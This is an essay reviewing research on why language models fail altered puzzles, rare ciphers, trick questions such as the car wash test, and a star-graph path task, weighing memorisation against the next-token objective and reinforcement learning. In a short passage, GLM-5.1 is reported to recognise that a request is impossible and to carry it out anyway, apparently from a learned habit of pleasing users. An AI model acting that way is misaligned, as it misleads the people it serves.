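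To test whether the models could solve the easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues had o1 and a Gemini model rewrite each altered puzzle in a new setting with the same logic. For example, chameleons that change colour when they meet became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the reworded versions, by 5 to 19 points.

This check is weakened by how Malek and colleagues selected the puzzles. They kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could solve it, but they had chosen altered puzzles that were hard for models. This selection would produce a gap in scores even if the wording made no difference. Also, o3, the strongest model in the table, scored 73% on the originals of these 64 puzzles and 75% on the altered versions, so it had no deficit on the altered versions to explain.

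Other failures in the study have little to do with famous texts. Malek and colleagues also wrote programs that generate simple but tedious problems of any length. In one task, a model had to pick which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. With formulas up to four levels deep, o1 was right at least 98% of the time. At twelve levels, its accuracy fell to between 35% and 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek R1 could plan a trip to five of ten cities 90% of the time when it had five tries, but a trip to eight of twenty only 5% of the time. Malek and colleagues mostly blame small errors that accumulate over many steps, which would happen under any training objective.

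They also blame unfamiliar material, but their evidence for this is mixed. When they replaced the single letters in the hardest formulas with random strings, o1's accuracy at finding the negation dropped from 75% to 62%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% on both versions.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

An earlier version of the test changed the rules of a task instead of the details of a puzzle. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and gave each an unusual condition that left the general method the same. For example, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that the first item of a list is numbered 1 instead of 0. When asked what short programs would output, GPT-4 got 73.5% right in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, even when it could reason step by step.

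To check whether GPT-4 had missed the instruction, the researchers also gave it very simple programs, such as one that looks up a single item in a list. It answered 90.9% of these correctly under the ThonPy rule. It could therefore follow the rule, but it often failed to apply it throughout a longer program. This doesn't prove the two languages were equally hard for it, because applying a rule repeatedly can be harder than applying it once.

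Arithmetic provides better evidence that frequency matters. In base 9 there is no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10, 74% in base 16, 60% in base 8, 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic. Its scores for different cipher shifts also followed how common the shifts are. After sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%, so it could do most of these sums.

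### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the nearest car wash is only 50 metres from home, is it better to walk there or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question has no famous original with a different answer, but much text recommends walking short distances.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, so success on this question is a poor guide to general ability. Of 10,000 people given the same question and only two buttons to choose from, 71.5% chose driving.

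A model can also get this question right for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might choose driving because it generally picks the more cautious option. Checking this requires a second question in which the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. They wrote 100 such pairs on everyday subjects, had people check them, and fixed the wording before testing any models on them, which avoids the selection problem in Malek and colleagues' puzzles.

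In July 2026 they tested ten models on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the hidden requirement essentially every time it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18% of the cases where it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best combined score, slightly above that of the people who had checked the questions. Questions like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest, and GPT-5.4 answered 47% of them correctly. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

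Somewhat newer models have trouble with harder traps. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 55% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 46%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers revised and selected the requests to make models fail. Developers have since released stronger models.

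Li and colleagues' most informative experiment varied the distance. For seven models with public weights, they measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop. A model that treated the car as a strict requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, with a flat curve. None did. Every model's curve for the car wash had nearly the same shape as its curve for the coffee shop, but was lower by a roughly constant amount:

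score for car wash ≈ score for coffee shop − constant

Six of the seven models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. Subtracting its constant of about 2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. So it got the question right because its preference for walking was weak, but in Wunderlich's differently worded format it chose driving only once in ten tries.

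Bayes' rule also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for a given piece of evidence. The curves therefore fit the explanation given for the cipher errors, with the models combining a strong expectation about short distances with weaker evidence from the word "wash". But Li and colleagues measured only the models' choices, so the networks may be producing the same curves in another way.

### Memorised answers, assumed slips and overlooked details

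When a model fails an altered version of a famous puzzle, the obvious explanation is that it has memorised the original solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 riddles from the web. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals.

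Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. A general weakness at riddles would lower both scores, so this is strong evidence that memorising a riddle makes a model worse at the altered version. However, the result is a correlation, and the most widely copied riddles may differ from the rest in other ways. *Phantom Recall* (2025) likewise found stock solutions in models' answers to 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

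A more charitable explanation is that the model assumes the user made a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars driving away from each other will meet has probably mistyped the question, and answering the usual version might be helpful. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with 158 pairs of Chinese text problems, including that one. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. When the prompt included a notice that the problem was correct and should be taken literally, the drop was still 47 points. The notice helped o1 more than most, raising its score on altered problems from 30% to 41%, so assuming a mistake may explain some of its errors, but it can't explain most of them. The explanation also fits the river crossing badly, because a model that had read 300 kg as a typing error for 100 kg would not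 have put Alex and Brook in the boat together. Nor does it fit ThonPy well, because the instructions there stated the change.

In many cases, the model clearly represents the changed detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared 290 kg with 300 kg, and GPT-4 could apply the ThonPy rule to a simple list. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, and then recommended walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues found that models that had gone along with an impossible request could often state the relevant fact when asked about it separately. These results are evidence that the models did not lack the relevant knowledge. The detail may still have been encoded too weakly to influence the answer, but none of these studies examined a model's internals to find out.

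Post-training may also contribute. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but carried out the impossible request anyway in 44% of Wu, Xue and colleagues' cases. A bias towards familiar solutions doesn't obviously explain why a model would identify the flaw and then carry on. A tendency to do what users ask, learned in post-training, would explain it more directly.

### Repeated text and the training objective

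Memorisation and next-token prediction are only partly competing explanations. A network that lowers its loss on a riddle copied across thousands of web pages will learn the riddle's answer, so the objective and the data produce the memory together. The experiments can distinguish the effect of memorised text from an inability to solve the problem, and the effect of how common a rule is from that of how closely it resembles the usual rule. None of them changed the training objective, so they do not isolate its effect. A network trained to fill in hidden words could learn from the same copies of the cowboy riddle and could well give the same answer about the horse.

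There is also no obvious reason for reading from left to right to be a handicap here, because the model has the whole question, including the changed detail, before it starts to answer.

The comparison of two networks suggested for ciphers would work here too. Researchers could invent trick riddles, put between one and a thousand copies of each into the shared training text, and test both networks on altered versions. If errors rose equally in both networks as the number of copies increased, repetition would be enough to explain them.

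Writing one token at a time might still make the error harder to recover from. Once Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written that the group couldn't cross together, a schedule of several trips was the natural way to continue. Some results with the car wash question fit this idea. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the bare question correctly, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before recommending anything. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly all 100 times with the same instructions, but at most 30% of the time when they were part of a longer prompt.

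Both studies used only the question whose correct answer is to drive, so the instructions might just have made the models more cautious. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model made the model reliably better at telling the two situations apart.

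## The same easy tasks given to reasoning models

Reasoning models provide a rough test of how much the training objective matters. Developers also train these models on next-token prediction first, but then add reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If the errors on ciphers and altered puzzles come from next-token prediction, reinforcement learning should reduce them, since a likely-sounding but wrong answer earns no reward.

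### Rewarding the whole answer

In next-token training the text is fixed, and every token in it is a target. In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model writes the text itself. It receives a question q with a known answer a, and writes an output o, usually a long chain of thought followed by an answer. A program compares that answer with a and returns a reward r, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to raise the average reward, which *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes as

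J = E[r(o, a)]

The average covers the questions and the model's outputs for them. An optimisation algorithm raises J by making the tokens in successful outputs more probable and the tokens in failures less probable. Every chain of thought that ends in the right answer gets the same reward, however odd its wording, and "chanted" gets as much reward as a more common word would.

The reward still does little to make improbable correct answers more likely. With a reward of 1 or 0, J is the probability p of answering correctly, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the pass rate. The paper contrasts this with ordinary supervised training, which raises the logarithm of p. The slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, so if the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the logarithm weights the same small improvement a thousand times as heavily. The model also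 has to produce a right answer before it can be rewarded, and at those odds sixteen attempts have less than a 2% chance of including one. As *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes, correct but improbable answers therefore get rare, small updates, while answers that were already probable dominate the training. A bias against improbable text could survive this process even though nothing rewards the bias.

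*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an extreme case with puzzles that chain four operations on a string, such as rotating it or shifting its letters. Reinforcement learning alone left a model below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, on half the training budget.

Reasoning models still generate text one token at a time, both in the chain of thought and in the answer. Their token probabilities used to estimate how a text would continue, but now also reflect which tokens tend to lead to a reward.

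### The old tests on o1

OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it part of their earlier test set. OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought secret but reported how many tokens they contained, so the researchers had a second measure of difficulty.

On the cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. Although o1 was far more accurate, the gap between probable and improbable sentences grew from 38 percentage points to 45. Accuracy also rose with output probability on the other three tasks in this part of the test: Pig Latin, article swapping and reversing a list. These figures can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not published how it made o1, and the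 two models probably differ in other ways.

o1 also wrote more tokens when the right answer was improbable, on all four tasks. McCoy and colleagues read this as a sign that such answers were harder for it. Some of the extra length may have been sensible checking, though, since a decoded message that reads like gibberish is usually a sign of a mistake.

Task frequency mattered much less. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 was clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they compared the common shift of 13 with the rare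 shift of 12. o1 did equally well on both when the hidden sentence was probable, but did worse on the rare shift when the sentence was improbable.

The Bayesian account of the cipher errors predicts this combination, since the weaker evidence from a rare cipher is enough when the prior favours the same answer. However, accuracy on the probable sentences was again close to its maximum, which could also have hidden a difference between the shifts.

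o1 produced far more tokens for the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks, and about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks.

### Probability inside the chain of thought

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why o1 might still be sensitive to probability. The model generates its chain of thought as text, so it may favour probable continuations there too. If it compares several chains, it might also favour the one whose answer looks more plausible. They could not test either idea because o1's reasoning was hidden.

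Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 decode single words in a shift cipher, writing out its reasoning letter by letter. Its accuracy varied with the probability of the answer, how common the shift was and how many steps through the alphabet the shift required. A shift of 13 requires the most steps but is also the most common, so the peak in accuracy there points to memorisation.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how several factors affect the chance of a correct answer. Each of the three influences had a clear effect when the regression controlled for the others, but the probability of the coded input did not.

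They also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. If the steps gave S, T, A, Z, a model biased towards real words might still answer "STAY". For each row below, GPT-4 decoded 100 words.

| Correct answer | Shift | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable word | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
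| Probable word | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable string | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable string | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 correctly decoded every letter of 21 improbable strings but then gave the wrong word for 14 of them, even though it only had to copy the letters. A bias toward probable output, which hurt it here, often helped when the answer was a probable word, and in 34 such cases GPT-4 gave the right answer despite faulty steps. It did this more often at a shift of 13, perhaps because it had also memorised how to decode words directly, without the steps.

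This is more direct evidence for a bias towards probable text than a difference in accuracy would be, because the error occurs in a step that needs no knowledge of ciphers. The tokenizer might still contribute. Every word was two tokens long, but GPT-4 had to assemble those tokens from single letters, and an unfamiliar pair may be harder to assemble.

Writing out the letters still helped GPT-4. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to roughly what it had been without any steps. Yet even a correct written rule does not guarantee a correct answer. Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o write out a table of which letter stands for which before encoding or decoding a text. All of its well-formed tables were correct, but at a shift of 9 it got only 2% of the English texts right.

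### What next-token training can learn from written steps

Malach (2023) proves in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that next-token prediction can teach any procedure a computer can carry out efficiently, if the training text contains the right steps. These failures therefore don't necessarily mean that next-token prediction is a poor way to teach a procedure.

The proof uses linear predictors, which are much simpler than a Transformer. A linear predictor scores each possible next token by adding up weights for the tokens so far, and writes the one with the highest score. It can't compute some very simple functions in one go. A standard example is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits x₁ and x₂ is 1. With one intermediate token it becomes easy:

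- Write a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and a = 0 otherwise.
- Write the answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each line is a weighted sum with a threshold, which a linear predictor can compute. For the inputs 1 and 1, a is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is correctly 0. Any efficient computer program corresponds to a reasonably small circuit of such threshold steps, and the predictor can write the result of one step per token. The predictor can also feasibly learn these steps, because teacher forcing turns each one into a linear classification problem, which known algorithms solve quickly.

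The theorem requires training texts that correctly spell out the intermediate steps of the computation. These texts can be very long, and Malach introduces the term "length complexity" for the number of intermediate tokens a problem requires. The theorem also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. For a chain of 300 steps to fail less than 3% of the time, his guarantee requires an error rate of at most 0.01% per step.

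In one experiment, a network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked solutions and got 96.9% right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. A custom tokenizer, with single tokens for products of two digits such as "3×5", helped somewhat.

So the next-token objective doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning to decode ciphers. But Malach's training data leaves out the conflict that seems to cause the cipher errors, because the earlier tokens always determine the next one and no probable but wrong continuation competes with it. Such competition is common in web text, which also probably often gives a coded message and its solution without the steps in between. With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write those steps, because the model tries its own and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. As with the string puzzles, this works only if some attempts already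 succeed.

### Newer models and historical ciphers

Results from 2025 show that reasoning training helped unevenly. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 262 invented private messages, each encrypted separately with nine ciphers. They gave the models three solved examples from which to work out the rule. An answer counted only if every character was right.

| Model | Reasoning model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Reversed text | Average of nine ciphers |
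|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 38% | 3% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 32% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 83% | 75% | 64% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 73% | 59% | 11% | 26% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 46% | 68% | 5% | 20% |
| o1 | Yes | 60% | 79% | 15% | 41% |

The two OpenAI reasoning models did better on Atbash, the reversed-alphabet cipher, than on rot-13, even though rot-13 is more common. This is the opposite of a task-frequency effect. But all three reasoning models in the table were worse than the other models at reversing text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, had the best average. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't improve performance on every exact task, and it isn't the only way to make models good at such tasks.

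Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the output-probability test on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent studies test different things. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) finds that a better prompting method helps more on rare cipher shifts than on common ones, but it uses older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better when a prompt uses more frequent wording, which concerns the input rather than the probability of the output.

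General-purpose models have solved ciphers much harder than shift ciphers. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times in October 2026, Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve a letter from 1809, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters that gave the positions of French and allied troops. He needed to learn very little about codebreaking. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), he gave the model a blurry scan from a 1969 journal, and it transcribed the marks and broke the code. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped break two Enigma messages, leaving seven unbroken.

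A model that can do this is not generally bad at ciphers. The successes are weaker evidence about the effect of output probability. Nearly every historical message is meaningful text, so a bias towards such text would cause errors mainly when the message was nonsense or contained an odd word. The models also worked for hours and could test their guesses. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, discusses a reported 44-minute solution of a 370-year-old cipher and similarly writes that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. A reader linked to a claimed refutation of that solution. Human codebreakers have also long risked producing fluent but wrong decipherments, and Church had Tomokiyo check his result.

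Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI solve them. That resembles a task-frequency effect, but a human codebreaker with little material would have the same problem.

### Whether post-training changes what a model is

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper argues that today's chatbots are no longer "simply next-token predictors". When she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, which has had no post-training, it continued the sentence with invented history, whereas a modern chatbot answers the question. A modern chatbot can also write deliberately surprising text on request, which suggests to Piper that prediction is an ability it can use, even in reverse, rather than a good description of what it is. She attributes almost all of its intelligent behaviour to post-training.

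A reader replied below the column that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions" and that nearly all the information was there beforehand.

This dispute is partly about words. The reader is right that the model always outputs a probability for each possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate how any existing body of text continues, so Piper is right about the objective. Her comparison with GPT-2 can't show how much post-training contributes, though, because GPT-2 is also tiny and seven years old. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems without post-training, and reinforcement learning raised this to 84%.

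*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, measured how far predictions shift by comparing a 32-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning. The two versions gave almost the same probabilities at more than 83% of token positions under one method and more than 98% under the other. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three. This is good evidence for the reader's description, although high agreement is expected because most tokens in any text are nearly determined by the words before them.

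The few differences have a large effect on accuracy. Under the milder method, the team let the original model write solutions to competition mathematics problems but took fewer than 4% of the tokens from the trained model. Accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Replacing about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's solutions with the original model's tokens eliminated the gain.

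Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a gain comes only from making the original model more decisive. On 120 harder competition problems, the original model scored 10.0% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 19.3%. The original model scored 18.4% when it used the trained model's token wherever their first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. A sampling method that exaggerated the original model's own preferences brought no consistent gain. Forcing the original model to write "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had changed which token the model chose at particular points, and making the original model more decisive or forcing it to pause did not reproduce that change.

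Researchers still dispute whether this is a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that the original model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved as many problems as the trained one. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on a number game, and the models solved problems whose structure had not appeared in training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports mixed results. Models that had seen two-part problems in supervised training learned through reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen only single problems did not improve.

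A small shift in predictions could be enough to fix the cipher errors. Decoding "chanted" correctly depends on one choice between two words that both already have a fair probability, and reinforcement learning alters this kind of choice. Researchers could use the token-swapping method to test whether it does so here. They would have a model decode improbable sentences before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether the trained version chooses differently at the words where the familiar answer is wrong.

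## Finding a path through a star-shaped graph

Nobody has retrained a model with a different objective to see whether it still makes the errors on ciphers and altered puzzles. Researchers have run this kind of test on a much smaller problem, in which a network has to find the right path through a star-shaped graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the problem because they thought the most popular argument against next-token prediction overlooked a more basic way that next-token prediction can fail.

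### The argument that errors compound

The popular argument is that small errors add up over a long answer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made it in a 2024 lecture, and researchers on imitation learning, which trains machines to copy a demonstrator, had made a similar one by 2010. Suppose that a question has one correct answer, n tokens long, and that a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, even when all the earlier tokens are right. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

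P(no errors) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, this is about 13%. To get 90% of answers right at that length, the model would need an error rate of about 0.05% per token.

The formula treats every token as an equal and independent risk, but in most text a few tokens are hard to predict and the rest are nearly certain. If only ten of the 200 tokens carried a 1% risk and the others none, 90% of the answers would be right. The risk can also grow as the model writes. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) shows theoretically that a planner's chance of error increases as irrelevant text accumulates in its context, and that this chance stays fixed if the context holds only what the next step needs.

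The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a program could check the model's work and send the model back to the last correct step to try again. Suppose the 200 tokens form a 20-line proof. At a 1% error rate, each ten-token line is right about 90% of the time, so a model with a perfect checker would finish after writing about 22 lines. Checkers like this exist for formal proofs and computer code, but not for most prose.

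Both the argument and the reply are based on the assumption that the model predicts the next token well when everything before it is correct. But training may fail to produce a good next-token predictor, and then even the first step of an answer can be a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan set out to show that this can happen even on an easy task with plenty of training data.

### A small star

Their graph has a central node with several arms, all equally long. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms and ten numbered nodes:

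- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model doesn't see the arms laid out like this. It gets a shuffled list of the connections, each written as a pair with the node nearer the centre first:

5 10 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 8 2 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 1 3 | 4 5 | 9 1

It then gets the start, 4, and the goal, 7, and has to write the path between them, which is 4 8 2 7.

Starting from 4, there are three possible first steps, and the pairs "4 8", "4 5" and "4 9" don't show which one leads to 7. A solver would have to follow each arm to its end. Working backward from 7, there is only one option at each step. The only pair ending in 7 begins with 2, and the only pair ending in 2 begins with 8, which connects to 4. The solver then writes the path in reverse. The only difficulty is that the model has to work out the path before it writes the first step.

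### How training loses the lesson

Teacher forcing turns the example into three separate problems, each of which shows the model the correct earlier nodes:

| Shown after the graph and the goal | To predict | Simplest way to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Find the pair that begins with 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the pair that begins with 2 |

The second and third problems need only one lookup, which networks learn quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Here, the correct earlier nodes are the cue. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it solves both problems almost perfectly, so they add almost nothing to the loss and the model learns nothing more from them.

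The shortcut matters because the later nodes could have taught the model to work backwards. Without the correct prefix, the model would have to go back one step from 7 to predict 2, and two steps to predict 8. With the shortcut, it doesn't need to learn the easier step, so it has to learn the harder one without learning the easier one first.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is extremely hard. Suppose that at each step the network could apply any of ten simple operations, such as "take the number before this one" or "take the number three places back". Four steps allow 10,000 combinations. If one of the four operations is wrong, the network will usually land on an unrelated node, so the loss does not indicate that the other three were right. Under certain assumptions, the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the length of the path.

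### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 random graphs: a small Transformer, Mamba, and GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already pretrained on web text. The node numbers ran from 0 to 99, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. They trained each network until it fitted the training examples, if it could. Where training took less compute, they continued for up to 500 passes through the data in case the general solution appeared late.

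On new graphs with d arms, the networks found the right path about one time in d, no better than picking an arm at random. The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In one version, the networks had to write the path from the goal to the start. In the other, they wrote it from the start to the goal, but a meaningless token replaced each of the correct earlier nodes, so they had to predict the whole path from the graph alone.

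| Arms, nodes per path | Chance | Standard, GPT-2 Large | Standard, Mamba | Reversed, GPT-2 Large | Reversed, Mamba | Prefix hidden, GPT-2 Large | Prefix hidden, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2, 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 10, 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 0% |
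| 20, 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To test for the shortcut, the researchers gave the standard networks a randomly chosen first step and let them continue. Except on the graphs with 20 arms, the networks followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This also rules out compounding errors as the cause, because a network trained on paths of 40 nodes completed nearly all of them when given a correct first step.

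GPT-2 Large still scored at chance when it had to predict only the first node, with no path after it and therefore no shortcut. So the first node is hard to learn even without interference from the shortcut. The shortcut does harm because the model uses it on the examples that would otherwise have made the first node learnable.

Hiding the prefix worked on only some graphs, because the networks usually could not fit even the training data without the shortcut. When GPT-2 Large succeeded on the five-arm graphs, it began by learning the nodes at the end of the path and learned the first node last, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards.

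Bachmann and Nagarajan write that nothing added after training can recover a plan from a model that has failed in this way. That is too strong for the star graph, because a program could make the model start down each arm in turn and stop when it reached the goal. But the program, not the model, would be doing the search, and this method would quickly become impractical on graphs that branch at every node.

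### Separating the objective from the architecture

Transformers and Mamba both failed at the original task, though both could follow connections backwards when writing the path in reverse. That success is limited evidence about the original task, because a network that writes each node as it goes never has to trace several steps internally. The two versions of GPT-2 Large that wrote the path forwards provide stronger evidence. On graphs with ten arms, the same network scored 10.3% when the correct prefix was visible in training and 97.8% when it was hidden. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but standard training did not find it.

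The networks that succeeded on reversed paths also learned by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, just like the ones that failed. This limits what the result shows about next-token prediction, because the objective caused failure only when the first word of the text depended on the last.

Another problem with the comparison is that both training and generation changed, since the network trained with a hidden prefix also generated its answers without seeing its own earlier nodes. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Transformers were trained to predict two or more upcoming tokens at each position, using an extra output for each additional token. The extra outputs were then removed, and the networks wrote one token at a time as usual. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, the standard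 networks stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Predicting one extra token during training raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training graphs. Because the data, the main network and the generation method were the same, this is the clearest evidence that the training objective can cause a failure on an easy task.

Huang and colleagues also explained why the extra token helps, using a two-layer Transformer and a graph with two arms of three nodes. The network has to predict the middle node, and the extra output has to predict the goal, which comes after the middle node. Predicting the goal requires only the first layer, which learns to pick it out of the question. The second layer can then learn to find the node that points to the one the first layer picked out. Under standard training, neither layer gets a useful signal until the other is already right. The proof covers only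 this simplified network, but an ordinary eight-layer Transformer trained on graphs with five arms showed similar attention patterns.

The extra token can help even when the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues tested a tree that branches at every node along the correct path, so that looking up the next connection never determines the next step. Standard networks began to learn this task with more data or parameters, but networks that predicted several tokens still did better in most settings.

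### Changing the data and keeping the objective

Success with another objective doesn't prove that next-token prediction has to fail. Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with a smaller Transformer, training it eleven times for each number of arms from two to five. It never learned the task but always learned the reversed version. He then shuffled whole arms instead of individual connections, so each arm's connections stayed together and in order. With the question placed before the graph, the network succeeded in every run, still using next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

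That change makes the task much easier, since the first node of an arm is always the same distance before its last node in the text. It also shows that part of the original difficulty comes from having to reassemble the arms from scattered pairs. The architecture adds to this difficulty because a standard language model reads in one direction, so when it processes a pair it can use only what came earlier in the list. It needs one rule for a connecting pair that has already appeared and another for one that comes later. Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution, but not that training would find it.

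He also tested networks that learn to fill in hidden nodes anywhere in the path and can read in both directions. A larger version learned the shuffled task in at least ten of eleven runs for every number of arms, helped by extra training examples that paired each graph with a different goal. A network trained the same way but with a separate component for reading the graph failed in every run at the larger size. The two differed only in architecture, so the training objective alone does not explain the failure.

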